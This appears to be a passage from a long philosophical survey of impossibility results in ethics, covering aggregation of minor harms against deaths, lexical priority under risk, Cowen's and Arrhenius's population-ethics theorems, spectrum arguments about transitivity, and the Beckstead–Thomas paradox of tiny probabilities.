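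A cruel majority is a simpler problem for theories that add up preferences. If a thousand spectators each want, with strength 1, to watch thugs beat a man, and he wants with strength 500 to escape, the sum favours the beating. Oesterheld says his method need not define or exclude "evil" goals. A theory that excluded them might be perfectly consistent, but someone would have to decide which goals are evil before adding anything up. Raising the strength of the victim's preference to 5,000 instead would only raise the number of spectators needed to outweigh it to 5,001.

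### How many headaches outweigh a life?

The same problem arises without cruel spectators. Norcross (1997), in *Comparing harms*, imagines a vast number of people with minor headaches that will last another hour unless someone kills an innocent person. If a death scores −1,000,000 and each headache −1, then 1,000,001 headaches are worse than the death. As long as every headache has the same negative score, some number of them will outweigh any finite score for the death. Many people find this unacceptable. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, notes that the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson thought it obviously true that lives come before headaches.

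Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, argues that ordinary judgments commit most of us to trading a life for enough headaches. It is better that one person die than that five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since those risks would kill five people on average. It also seems better that five million people each run that risk than that all of them have a headache for a day. By transitivity, one death is better than five million day-long headaches. Marginal Revolution's *Headaches* (2006) gives the real case of coal mining, in which some miners will die horribly, yet few of us think we must give up electricity. The post responds to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had avoided a yes or no answer partly by appealing to "quasi-lexical values".

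Someone who is sure that lives outrank headaches can reject Norcross's comparison between the risks and the headaches. A person who runs a small risk to cure her own headache is not sacrificing anybody else. Together, though, the risks amount to accepting about five deaths to cure five million headaches, which is exactly what is in dispute. This objection also implies that people should not drive to the pharmacy for painkillers, since the drive could kill a stranger, and hardly anyone believes that.

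Another way to avoid concluding that enough headaches are worse than a death is to give each additional headache less weight. Smith describes a scale on which the first headache scores −1, the second adds −½, the third −¼, and so on. The total never reaches −2, so a death that scores −2 is worse than any number of headaches. But the tenth person's headache then counts 1/512 as much as the first person's, even though it hurts just as much.

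### Lexical priority and small risks

Lexical priority makes one death worse than any number of headaches, while still counting every headache in full. If we again write outcomes as pairs of numbers, this time with deaths first, a death is (−1, 0) and a headache is (0, −1). A billion headaches score (0, −1,000,000,000), which ranks above a single death.

Now suppose that driving to the pharmacy carries one chance in 100 million of killing someone. The probability-weighted score of the drive is (−0.00000001, 0). Staying at home with the headache scores (0, −1), and it ranks higher because its first number is 0. Staying at home would still rank higher even if the drive could cure a billion headaches. Almost any two acts differ slightly in their risk of causing a death, so headaches would almost never affect what we should do.

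Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three ways to handle such risks and applies them to the view that an artistic masterpiece outweighs any amount of ordinary welfare. One way is to count every chance of a masterpiece, however small. All charitable money should then go to finding and training artists, since almost anyone has some tiny chance of producing one. Another is to count only certain outcomes, but then the priority of masterpieces never matters, because no donation is certain to produce one.

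The remaining possibility is that funding art takes priority over helping the poor once the chance of a masterpiece reaches a threshold, such as 10 percent. Suppose you have $20,000, and two artists each need $10,000 to keep working. Each has a 9 percent chance of producing a masterpiece. Neither gift reaches the threshold on its own, so each $10,000 should go to the poor. But the chance that at least one artist succeeds is 1 − 0.91², or about 17 percent, so the same threshold implies that you should fund both, even though it rules out each gift considered separately.

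Absolute bans produce the reverse. If a court convicts people only when the chance that they are innocent is one in 100,000, it will punish ten innocent people on average over a million convictions. The chance that it punishes none is about one in 22,000. Every conviction may be permissible if we apply a risk threshold to each case, but applying the same threshold to the whole series would require the court to close.

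Smith keeps the pairs of numbers but discards very small risks before calculating. With a cut-off of one in 50 million, the drive scores (0, 0), which is better than enduring the headache. But suppose a friend could treat a headache with a random pill from a pile of 100 million, of which one is deadly and the rest are painkillers. The chance of picking any particular pill is below the cut-off, so if we list each pill as a separate outcome, the rule discards every outcome. Smith therefore discards outcomes for being abnormal instead of improbable. Picking the deadly pill would be no more abnormal than picking any other, so the risk stays in the calculation and the friend should not take a pill.

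Huemer prefers to give every reason a finite weight and multiply it by the probability that the reason applies. On this approach, anyone who thinks the drive is worthwhile to cure one headache must count a death as no worse than 100 million headaches. This still sets an exchange rate between deaths and headaches, but it allows very strong protections of life.

### Cowen's theorem

Ten years before he spoke of quasi-lexical values, Cowen had turned the worry about one value swamping the others into a proof. Cowen (1996), in *What Do We Learn from the Repugnant Conclusion?*, considers theories that rank societies by weighing values such as culture, dignity and total utility, which is everyone's welfare added together. (The Repugnant Conclusion is the claim that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives.) He shows that no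 such theory can satisfy four axioms:

- Universal domain: the theory ranks all outcomes.
- The value of total utility: more total utility makes an outcome better in at least one respect.
- Value pluralism: no single value can always make up for shortfalls in all the others, however much of it there is.
- Nonvanishing value: additional amounts of a value never become negligible, so enough of it can always outweigh a small gain in another value.

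The proof keeps culture and dignity at a low level and adds utility one unit at a time, with each unit raising the society's score. Value pluralism puts a ceiling on that score, because otherwise enough utility would outscore a society far richer in everything else. A score that keeps rising but stays below a ceiling has to level off. If the ceiling is 100 and the units add 50, 25, 12.5 and so on, the twentieth adds less than 0.0001. Near the ceiling, no further amount of utility can make up for even a small loss of culture, which violates nonvanishing value.

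The same conflict arises without scores. Suppose a society has ten theatres. If enough extra utility can always make up for closing one theatre, we can close all ten, one at a time, and make each society better than the one before. By transitivity, the society with no theatres and enormous utility is better than the original. Value pluralism implies that there are some losses that no amount of utility can make up for.

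In this version, the theorem assumes that "better" is transitive, that there is no limit to how much utility a society could contain, and that a large cultural loss can be divided into steps, each of which utility can outweigh. Someone who thinks that nothing could make up for losing the last theatre rejects nonvanishing value at that step, and their view is consistent.

Cowen finds nonvanishing value the least persuasive axiom, since it seems less bad for one value to stop mattering at some point than for one value to make all the others irrelevant. He regards giving up universal domain as a surrender. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng gives up pluralism instead and accepts that utility can outweigh all other values.

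Cowen hesitates to drop nonvanishing value because limits on utility have strange results. If each additional life counts for less as the population grows, then discovering a census error, or intelligent beings on another planet, could drastically change the value of the lives we already knew about. Limiting the value of extra people also doesn't stop the same problem from arising in other ways. In one of his cases, making enough people's chairs slightly less comfortable adds up to something worse than torturing Prometheus for 200 million years. This case adds no people, and the people in the chairs may have excellent lives. We could limit how much small discomforts add up to, but then one person's discomfort would count for less because other people were uncomfortable too.

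Cowen concludes that a counterexample should not be enough to refute a theory, since every theory of the kind he considers will face some, and that we should compare how bad the counterexamples are. This seems reasonable when one value swamps another. We should be less lenient towards the genie that maximises pleasure, because no proof shows that a theory must leave out friendship.

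## Which plausible principles about populations are provably inconsistent?

Cowen's theorem is about a conflict between utility and the values of culture and dignity, so someone who cares only about people's welfare can ignore it. But principles about welfare alone also contradict each other when the number of people can vary, and some of these principles seem as hard to doubt as almost any in ethics.

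### The Repugnant Conclusion and mere addition

Parfit set out the Repugnant Conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). It is the claim that for any population of excellent lives, some population of lives barely worth living would be better, other things being equal. Such a life might contain just enough ecstasy to outweigh its agony, or its only pleasures might be muzak and potatoes.

Total utilitarianism, which ranks populations by the sum of everyone's welfare, implies this directly. On a scale where 0 is a life neither good nor bad for the person living it, 1,000 people at 100 have a total welfare of 100,000, while 100,001 people at 1 have a total of 100,001.

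Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox reaches the same conclusion without assuming that only total welfare matters. Start with 1,000 people at welfare level 100 and add 1,000 others at 50, who live across an ocean and never affect the first group. Their lives are well worth living, so adding them does not seem to make things worse. Now suppose that everyone has 80 instead. Average welfare rises from 75 to 80 and the inequality disappears, which looks like an improvement. Yet many people think that 2,000 people at 80 would be worse than 1,000 at 100. If they are right, and if the equal world is better than the unequal one, then by transitivity the original world is also better than the unequal one. This contradicts the judgment that adding the people across the ocean did not make things worse.

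Since 80 is still a very good life, you might decide that 2,000 people at 80 are no worse. But then you can add another 2,000 people at 40, share the welfare out again, and repeat these steps until you have an enormous population with lives barely worth living.

### A proof in three steps

The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius turned paradoxes like this one into a series of six theorems about the value of populations. His own proofs can run to many pages, but Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, gets most of them down to a few lines. One of the simplest theorems uses four conditions:

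- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in one of them has the same welfare, which is higher than anyone's in the other, then the equal population is better.
- Dominance Addition: if we make everyone better off and also add people whose lives are worth living, the result is at least as good as what we started with.
- Inequality Aversion: however many people are well off, if there are enough badly off people, it is at least as good to put everyone at any given level in between.
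- Quality: some population of excellent lives is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living, however large.

Let A be a population of 1,000 people at 100, and suppose that lives at 1, 2 and 3 are barely worth living.

1. Raise the 1,000 people to 101 and add 99,000 people at 1. By Dominance Addition, this population (Mixed) is at least as good as A.
2. Put all 100,000 people at 2, which leaves the total at 200,000. By Inequality Aversion, this population (Twos) is at least as good as Mixed.
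3. Raise everyone to 3. By Egalitarian Dominance, this population (Threes) is better than Twos.

By transitivity, Threes is better than A. Quality requires some population of excellent lives that no number of lives at 3 can beat. A is not such a population, and neither is a larger version of A. If it has a million people, we add 99 million at 1 and take the same steps.

Inequality Aversion requires that some number of people at 1 be enough, but that number need not be 99,000. Someone who gives extra weight to the fall from 101 to 2 could require ten million instead, and the proof would still work. To block the proof, they would have to hold that no number is enough.

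Arrhenius usually states Dominance Addition more cautiously, as the claim that Mixed is not worse than A. This allows that neither is at least as good as the other. Thomas points out that the proof then shows only that A is not at least as good as Threes, rather than that Threes is better than A. If A were at least as good as Threes, it would be better than Twos and therefore better than Mixed, which contradicts the cautious version of Dominance Addition. This weaker conclusion still contradicts Quality.

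In Parfit's paradox, the existing people gain nothing when others join them. Here they do gain, so anyone who rejects Dominance Addition has to say that things can get worse even though all the existing people are better off and all the newcomers are glad to be alive. They could argue that Mixed is very unequal, or that the newcomers deserve better than a life at 1. Even Parfit had doubts about adding people who are much worse off than everyone else, according to *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (Arrhenius 2000).

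### What each theory gives up

Average utilitarianism ranks populations by average welfare. Critical-level utilitarianism, which Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson developed, subtracts a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's welfare and ranks populations by the sum. With a critical level of 10, a life with welfare 1 adds −9 to the sum.

| Theory | A | Mixed | Twos | Threes | Gives up |
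|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 300,000 | Quality |
| Average | 100 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Dominance Addition |
| Critical-level | 90,000 | −800,000 | −800,000 | −700,000 | Dominance Addition |

Average and critical-level utilitarianism avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, but both imply what Arrhenius calls the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding people whose lives are worse than nothing can be better than adding people whose lives are worth living. Suppose population A has 1,000 people with an average welfare of 100, and we must add either one person in torment, at −100, or 99,000 people at 1. The tormented person lowers the average to about 99.8, while the 99,000 lower it to 1.99. With a critical level of 10, the tormented person reduces total value by 110 and the 99,000 reduce it by 891,000, so adding the tormented person is better on both theories.

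Average utilitarianism also implies that if everyone already lives in torment, adding people whose torment is slightly milder is an improvement, because it raises the average. This seems to me worse to accept than the Repugnant Conclusion, since nobody in the example has a life worth living and the only change is that more people suffer.

One compromise, Yew-Kwang Ng's theory, multiplies average welfare by 1 + k + k² + ..., with one term for each person and k between 0 and 1. It behaves like the total theory when there are few people and like the average theory when there are many. Arrhenius tests it with k = 0.9 and one person whose welfare is 100. If two people at 1 join her, the average is 34 and the score is 34 × 2.71, or about 92. If one person at −1 joins her instead, the score is 49.5 × 1.9, or about 94. The theory ranks adding the person with negative welfare higher, so it also implies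 the Sadistic Conclusion.

Theodore Sider described a different compromise, in which the best-off person counts in full, the next counts k times as much, the next k² times, and so on. People whose lives are worse than nothing are listed separately, starting with the worst off. Adding lives worth living never makes things worse, and the Repugnant Conclusion doesn't follow. But the theory favours the best off. If k is ½, two people at 10 score 15, while one at 14 and one at 4 score 16, despite having less total welfare. The theory also gives up Inequality Aversion, since the 1,000 people at 101 in Mixed score almost 202 by themselves, and no number of people at 2 can score more than 4. Sider did not endorse the theory, because of what it implies about distribution.

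Person-affecting views hold that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody. The simplest version counts gains and losses only for people who exist in both outcomes. Mixed is then better than A, because the original 1,000 people gain and the newcomers don't count. Twos is exactly as good as Mixed, because the original people lose 99 each and the other 99,000 people gain 1 each. Threes is better than Twos for everyone. But only the original people exist in both A and Threes, and they are each 97 worse off in Threes, so A is better than Threes and this version violates transitivity.

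It also violates Egalitarian Dominance when the two populations contain different people. If the 100,000 people at 3 are different people from the 100,000 at 2, nobody is better off in Threes, so Threes can't be better on this view. Yet a policy that led to happier people being born would seem good.

### The Very Repugnant Conclusion

Several philosophers, including R. M. Hare, Torbjörn Tännsjö and Huemer, accept the Repugnant Conclusion, and in 2021 Stéphane Zuber and many colleagues argued that a theory of population need not avoid it. They can answer a proof that relies on Quality by rejecting Quality. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, therefore looked for a conclusion that even they might want to reject.

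The Very Repugnant Conclusion is that for any population of excellent lives and any number of horrible lives, a population of those horrible lives plus enough lives barely worth living would be better. Total utilitarianism implies this too. A thousand people at −100 and 200,001 people at 1 have a total of 100,001, which is more than A's. Someone who thinks suffering matters more than happiness, for instance, could accept the Repugnant Conclusion and still reject this one.

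Arrhenius's theorem, which he later numbered as his sixth, states that no population axiology satisfies these five conditions:

- Egalitarian Dominance, as above.
- General Non-Extreme Priority: if enough people can go from lives barely worth living to excellent lives, that is at least as good as a slight gain for one other person, however badly off he is.
- Non-Elitism: a slight loss for one well-off person is acceptable if it brings enough worse-off people up to his new level.
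- Weak Non-Sadism: there is some number of horrible lives such that adding any number of people with lives worth living is at least as good as adding the horrible lives.
- Weak Quality Addition: whatever population already exists, there is some number of excellent lives and some number of horrible lives such that adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the horrible ones together with any number of lives barely worth living.

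Total utilitarianism violates Weak Quality Addition. Average and critical-level utilitarianism violate Weak Non-Sadism, because adding enough people at welfare level 1 can lower a population's score more than adding any given number of people in torment.

The theorem assumes that the ordering of populations is transitive but not that it is complete, and Arrhenius allows some lives to be unranked against each other. Leaving gaps in the ordering does not by itself avoid the theorem, because each of the five conditions requires one population to be at least as good as another, and a theory that leaves such a pair unranked rejects that condition.

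The proof first applies the modest conditions repeatedly to derive stronger ones. Non-Elitism covers a slight loss for one person, but applied repeatedly, it lets us lower any number of people from excellent lives to lives at 2, provided that enough people rise from 1 to 2. General Non-Extreme Priority covers a slight gain for one person. Repeated applications of it imply that raising any number of people from horrible lives to 3 is no better than giving enough other people excellent lives instead of lives barely worth living.

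The next lemma combines this result with Weak Quality Addition. Suppose we add only excellent lives to some existing population. Weak Quality Addition implies that it would be no better to replace some of them with horrible lives and any number of lives barely worth living. Applying General Non-Extreme Priority repeatedly then shows that turning the remaining excellent lives and the horrible ones into lives barely worth living would be no improvement either. So a large enough addition of excellent lives is at least as good as any huge addition of lives barely worth living, which is close to the old Quality condition. Anyone who accepts General Non-Extreme Priority will therefore find it hard to accept repugnant additions while rejecting very repugnant ones.

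The proof ends by comparing five populations. With suitable numbers of people, each is at least as good as the next, and the last is at least as good as the first.

| Population | Who is in it | Why it is at least as good as the next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Excellent lives and some horrible ones | General Non-Extreme Priority, repeated |
| 2 | Some of the same excellent lives, with everyone else at 3 | The lemma from Weak Quality Addition |
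| 3 | An enormous number of people at 3 | Egalitarian Dominance, which makes it better |
| 4 | Equally many people, all at 1 or 2 | Non-Elitism, repeated |
| 5 | All the excellent lives from population 1, with a huge number of people at 1 | Weak Non-Sadism, which leads back to population 1 |

Because population 3 is strictly better than population 4, transitivity makes population 1 better than itself.

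Thomas found a mistake in the proof, apparently in the lemma that uses Weak Quality Addition. That condition lets the number of horrible lives depend on who already exists. The lemma treats some of the excellent lives as part of the existing population, but the number of those excellent lives depends on the number of horrible ones. Thomas's repair amounts to setting the number of horrible lives, and how horrible they are, before we know who else exists. This makes Weak Quality Addition slightly stronger. He thinks that if we reject the stronger condition, we have to accept a conclusion not much less repugnant than the original one, though he admits that the difference between the two conclusions is hard to grasp.

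### Can slight losses turn an excellent life into a poor one?

We can move from excellent lives to poor ones by repeatedly applying a condition about slight losses only if a finite number of slight losses adds up to the whole difference in welfare. Arrhenius assumes that there are only finitely many welfare levels between any two. He doubts that lives could differ in welfare by ever finer amounts. Even if they could, he argues, we could choose a closely spaced set of levels with only finitely many between any two, and the proof would work for populations at those levels.

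Carlson (2015), in *On Some Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics*, shows that we can't always get from a high welfare level to a low one in finitely many slight steps. Suppose that welfare comes in a higher kind, such as deep friendship or great achievement, and a lower kind, such as mild pleasure, and that any amount of the higher kind outweighs every amount of the lower. We can write each life as a pair of numbers, with higher welfare first. If we start from (1, 0) and subtract one second of mild pleasure at a time, we pass through (1, −1) and (1, −2) but never reach (0, 5). To get there in finitely many steps, we have to drop the first number from 1 to 0 at some point, which is not a slight loss.

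This picture is consistent with Arrhenius's doubt about ever finer differences. If both numbers in each pair are whole numbers, every life has a level immediately above it and one immediately below it, but there are still infinitely many levels between (1, 0) and (0, 5).

Carlson then ranks populations by adding up the pairs, and calls the result non-Archimedean totalism, which satisfies all five conditions. Weak Quality Addition holds because excellent lives raise the first total, horrible lives lower it, and lives barely worth living don't change it. General Non-Extreme Priority holds because excellent lives raise the first total and a slight gain never changes it. Non-Elitism holds because a slight loss for one person reduces only lower welfare, and gains for enough other people can make up for it. Egalitarian Dominance and Weak Non-Sadism are easy to check. Carlson reports that Thomas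 had made much the same objection in a paper that Carlson saw only when his own was nearly finished.

This still violates one condition of the simplest theorem, Inequality Aversion. If the 1,000 people in A have higher welfare and nobody in Twos does, then Mixed beats Twos however many people we add. Carlson thinks this condition is doubtful anyway, because it implies that if enough people have poor lives, giving each of them one more second of mild pleasure is at least as good as raising a great many of them to the best life you can imagine. He adds that its name is misleading, since total utilitarianism satisfies it but gives no weight to inequality. Thomas (2018) also calls the condition "supposedly egalitarian" in *Some possibilities in population axiology*.

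Some philosophers have found it plausible that welfare works like this. Parfit thought that a century of ecstasy would be better for him than an eternity of muzak and potatoes, even though each day of the eternity would have some constant value. James Griffin made a similar claim about fifty years of life with friendship, understanding and beauty. Carlson suggests that no single ingredient of welfare has to be superior. A life with only one or two kinds of good thing may be impoverished however much of them it contains, and adding the first friendship is never a slight improvement.

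But friendship can be very slight, as with a neighbour you nod to once a year. Suppose a finite series of small changes, such as slightly weakening a friendship, leads from an excellent life to a life of muzak and potatoes. If enough lives at each stage could outweigh any number at the stage before, then by transitivity enough muzak lives would outweigh the excellent ones. So if no number of muzak lives can do that, then at some stage there must be a number of lives that no number of slightly worse lives can outweigh. Elliott Thornley makes this argument in *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology*. The way out is to leave many populations unranked. He argues that views without lexical priority face a similar dilemma, so the difficulty may not favour either side.

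### Giving up transitivity

Temkin and the philosopher Stuart Rachels would rather give up the transitivity of "better". They could say that Threes is better than Twos, Twos is at least as good as Mixed, Mixed is at least as good as A, and A is better than Threes. Without transitivity, these claims don't contradict each other.

Arrhenius (2022), in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, replaces transitivity with what he calls Maximality, the weaker requirement that any set of populations include at least one that is not worse than any other. He uses slightly stronger conditions to make every step of the paradox an improvement. Each population is then worse than some other one, which violates Maximality.

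A critic might answer that we should stop ranking populations and ask only what we ought to do. David Boonin has suggested that the paradox can be solved this way. We can say that choosing Mixed over A is permissible, that we ought to choose Twos over Mixed and A over Threes, and that we ought to choose A when all the options are available. These verdicts are consistent because what is permissible can depend on the alternatives.

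Arrhenius gets around this by writing the conditions for choices in which other options may be present. Suppose a government can bring about any of the four populations. (He makes the equal population slightly better off on average than the unequal one, which we could do here by adding one more person at 1 and adjusting the other populations to match.)

- Choosing Twos is wrong, because Threes is available and everyone in it is better off.
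- If choosing Twos is wrong, so is choosing Mixed, which is unequal and has a lower average.
- If choosing Mixed is wrong, so is choosing A, where the original people are worse off and nobody else gets to live.
- If choosing A is wrong, so is choosing Threes, where all the lives are barely worth living.

Every option is wrong, so this is a moral dilemma of the kind that Brown's second condition excludes. Arrhenius thinks that under any acceptable morality, a person can always avoid acting wrongly.

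The step from Mixed to A looks weak to me. Choosing Mixed may be wrong because the government could have shared its benefits with the 99,000 people at 1. If it chooses A, those people don't exist, so it can't treat them unfairly. Horton's case has the same structure. Saving one child is wrong when you could save both with no further sacrifice, but saving neither may still be permissible. Arrhenius concedes that this condition may not be sensitive enough to the alternatives. He says we can replace it with conditions that are harder to doubt in any context, such as a ban on adding a large enough number of horrible lives when we could add people with lives worth living instead. Together with versions of Quality, Egalitarian Dominance and a mild egalitarian condition, these replacements still produce a dilemma.

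### When we don't know who will exist

Nobody can choose with certainty which population will exist. A government that raises the cost of childcare changes the chances that various children will be born, but it doesn't know which of them will be. The conditions above apply only to rankings of populations, not to rankings of gambles between them, so one might hope that a satisfactory theory of gambles is still possible.

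*Population Ethics under Risk* (Arrhenius and Stefánsson 2019) closes this gap with a principle called Population State Dominance. One gamble is better than another if it gives at least as good a population whatever happens, and a better one in some case that might happen. Suppose we toss a coin. Heads leads to the same population whatever we choose, and tails leads to A, Mixed, Twos or Threes, depending on our choice. The gambles then rank the same way as their tails outcomes, so the gamble on Threes is both better than the gamble on A and no better than it. The paper shows this with an even shorter theorem, but the method also works for the others.

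Risk creates new problems for the standard theories if we rank gambles by their probability-weighted scores. Total utilitarianism avoids the Sadistic Conclusion, but it implies something similar about gambles. One gamble has a 99.9 percent chance of producing 1,000 people at −100 and a 0.1 percent chance of producing 200 million people at 1. Its expected total is −99,900 + 200,000 = 100,100, so it ranks above getting A for certain, even though it will almost surely produce nothing but misery.

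Average utilitarianism avoids the Repugnant Conclusion but will accept a high risk of a vast population with lives barely worth living. A 99.9 percent chance of such a population at welfare level 1, with a 0.1 percent chance of people at level 100,000, has a probability-weighted average of about 101, which beats a certain outcome with everyone at 100. Critical-level utilitarianism behaves similarly. Arrhenius and Stefánsson note that both theories could avoid this by limiting how good a life can be. Much of the problem comes from multiplying by probabilities, as they acknowledge, and would arise for large enough prizes of any kind.

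The extended theorems still don't rule out Carlson's view, because their conditions still rely on slight losses of welfare. Thornley (2021), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology*, closes this gap by using slight increases in risk instead. Even if no finite number of slight losses leads from an excellent life to a poor one, a finite number of small shifts in probability can lead from the certainty of an excellent life to the certainty of a poor one.

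One reader, Ben West, took Thornley to be assuming that a high chance of an orange can be better than a small chance of an apple, even if no number of oranges is worth one apple. West objected that anyone who gives apples lexical priority would prefer any chance of an apple to any chance of an orange. Thornley replied with a comparison closer to his own conditions. Suppose you prefer apples to oranges and oranges to bananas, and would not trade one apple for any number of oranges. The first offer is an apple and a thousand bananas for certain. The second is a thousand oranges for certain, plus a 99.9 percent chance of an apple and otherwise one more orange. It seems reasonable to take the second offer, since it replaces a thousand bananas with a thousand oranges at only a slight risk to your apple. Someone could consistently refuse any extra risk of losing an apple, but they would have the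 same trouble as the person who would never drive to the pharmacy for painkillers.

Another reader, Michael St Jules, proposed a function that allows for such trades. It counts higher welfare in whole units and compresses the total of lower welfare into a range one unit wide, much like the formula for lies and happiness. A guaranteed unit of higher welfare then outweighs any amount of lower welfare, but a 0.1 percent risk of losing one lowers the expected value by only 0.001, which a large enough gain in lower welfare can offset.

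Thornley answered that this function satisfies only a weaker version of his conditions. The original conditions require a single level of risk that is small enough whatever the rest of the population is like. On St Jules's function, the more lower welfare other people already have, the less any further amount adds, so the acceptable risk keeps shrinking. St Jules replied that requiring one level of risk for every case is not very intuitive and that the theorems depend heavily on this requirement, and Thornley agreed. The function also has the drawback that, like the scale on which each additional headache counts for less, it makes one person's pleasure matter less because strangers are enjoying themselves.

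## Which other moral principles cannot all be satisfied?

The population theorems compare worlds that differ in who exists. Similar conflicts arise when the same people exist whatever we do, and some of these conflicts can occur with only one person.

### From torture to headaches in small steps

Most people think it is worse for two people to suffer a year of slightly less intense pain than for one person to be tortured for a year. It seems worse again if four people suffer pain slightly milder than that, and so on. After 25 such steps, 33,554,432 people have a mild headache for a year. If every step makes things worse and "worse" is transitive, the headaches are worse than the torture. Many people find that absurd, even when the number of headaches goes up.

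Stuart Rachels published the first such argument, now called a spectrum argument, in 1993. *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than* (Nebel 2018) describes his version, in which one person's pain doubles in length at each step, from a year of agony to more than 33 million years of something like a hangnail.

Norcross builds a chain of misfortunes from death through mutilations, broken ankles and sprained ankles to headaches. Hardly anyone thinks that one sprained ankle is worse than billions of headaches, so enough headaches can outweigh at least some worse injuries. Breaking the chain requires a misfortune so bad that no number of slightly lesser misfortunes could outweigh it. Death is the most likely candidate, but then one death would be worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe.

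In *Rethinking the Good*, Larry Temkin (2014) describes putting both halves of the argument to an audience of about forty people. All of them preferred a pain to a slightly milder one that lasted two, three or five times as long. They then compared two very long lives, one with fifteen mosquito bites a month and two years of torture, and the other with sixteen bites a month and no torture. All but one preferred the second life, however long the lives were. Temkin estimates that well over 95 percent of the thousands of people he has asked over the years give these answers. Both answers seem natural, though a show of hands at a philosophy lecture is a poor survey.

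For many years, Temkin concluded that "better" is not transitive. By 2014, he thought that this was too strong, and that he had found an impossibility argument with three premises:

- "Better" is transitive.
- A pain is better than one that is only slightly less intense but lasts much longer.
- A pain that seriously damages a life is worse than one that hardly affects it, however long the milder pain lasts.

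He compares himself to a juggler who has to drop a ball and can't bear to drop any of them.

Temkin still thinks transitivity could fail, because the considerations that matter may depend on which outcomes we are comparing, as in the example of the cars. Multiplying intensity by duration seems right when we compare two similar pains, but not when we compare torture with mosquito bites.

Norcross shows how awkward this would be for someone who has to act. The driver of a runaway trolley must choose one of three tracks. One leads to a death, one to a million broken legs and one to ten billion mild headaches. Suppose the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches, and the headaches are better than the death. Whichever track the driver chooses, another would have been better.

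### Does giving up transitivity help?

Nebel argues that giving up transitivity doesn't remove the contradiction. Suppose we add three years of ecstasy to each life in Rachels's series, and this is just enough to make the first life, with its year of agony, neither good nor bad overall. (The amount can be increased if agony needs more compensation.) The fourth life has the same ecstasy but eight years of pain that is nearly as intense, so it is bad. Each later life seems worse than the one before it. If anything worse than a bad life is also bad, then every later life is bad, including the last, which has three years of ecstasy and a very long period of mild discomfort. But the first life seems worse than the last, so it must be bad too, which contradicts our assumption that it is neither good nor bad.

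Instead of transitivity, this argument uses only the principle that whatever is worse than something bad is itself bad. Someone could reply that whether a life is bad depends on what we compare it with. That is hard to believe when we imagine choosing whether to create a child with one of these lives, because the alternative is always to create nobody.

Most philosophers keep transitivity and reject one of the other judgments. Norcross rejects the judgment about the two ends of his chain, because he thinks that enough headaches can outweigh a life. He points out that raising a speed limit can be an improvement, even though a few people die and the only benefit is that many others save a little time.

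Others reject one of the steps, though no particular step looks wrong. The paradox of the heap has the same feature. Taking one grain from a heap never seems to leave something that isn't a heap, but taking enough grains does. The usual explanation is that "heap" is vague. Thomas (2022), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, constructs a spectrum argument for which the same explanation must be right. In this argument, one pleasure "outdoes" another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and has more total intensity. The argument uses a series of pleasures, each twice as long as the last and slightly less intense. Each seems to outdo the one before, because so small a drop in intensity can't turn ecstasy into something less. But the last pleasure is barely noticeable, so it can't outdo the first.

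"Outdoes" is transitive by definition, so one of the steps must fail. Suppose there are 25 steps and 25 equally reasonable places to say that ecstasy stops. Each place makes a different step fail. Every step therefore holds for 24 of the 25 places, which explains why it seems true.

Thomas doesn't claim that every spectrum argument works like this. If the torture argument does, then somewhere in the series, a barely detectable drop in pain matters more than any increase in the number of people who suffer it. Vagueness would explain why we can't say where this happens, but it gives us less reason to believe that it does happen.

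In *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, Zhang (2024) defends a criterion of right action on which numbers count in some trade-offs but not in others, so that we should save several lives rather than one, but no number of headaches outweighs a life. This fits what most people say about each case. But if we apply a rule of this kind to one pair at a time, it can endorse every step from torture to headaches and still reject the overall move, so it needs to be supplemented to handle a choice like the trolley driver's.

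### A very good chance of almost nothing

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) gives a similar argument using probabilities, which have a precise scale. This suggests that the trouble doesn't come just from vagueness about the intensity of pain, which nobody knows exactly how to measure.

You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years but works with probability 0.999. You accept. He then offers a hundred years, with a probability again only 0.1 percent lower, and he keeps making offers like this.

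| Trades | Years of happy life | Probability | Expected years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 | 9.99 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 | 99.8 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.997 | 997 |
| 50,000 | 1 followed by 50,000 zeros | less than 1 in a billion trillion | a number with 49,979 digits |

Each trade looks too good to refuse. But after 693 trades the ticket is more likely to fail than to work, and after 50,000 you will almost certainly die that night.

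Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of such gambles is timid, reckless or non-transitive. A *timid* theory sometimes refuses a slightly lower chance of a prize, however much larger the prize becomes. A *reckless* theory would give up any certain good for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough prize. If a theory isn't timid, then for any prize there is a bigger one that makes up for a slightly lower chance. We can therefore start with a certain prize and keep lowering the chance while raising the prize, so that each gamble is better than the last, until the chance is as small as we like. If the theory is also transitive, the final gamble is better than the certain prize, so the theory is reckless.

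Anyone who maximises expected years of life is reckless, because each trade multiplies the expected number by 9.99. The natural way to avoid this is to cap the value of the prize. Suppose x years are worth 100x/(x + 100), which approaches 100 but never reaches it. The first five trades are then worthwhile, leading to a 99.5 percent chance of 100,000 years, but the sixth is not. Stopping there seems sensible, but the theory is timid, because no prize would be big enough to justify the next 0.1 percent of risk.

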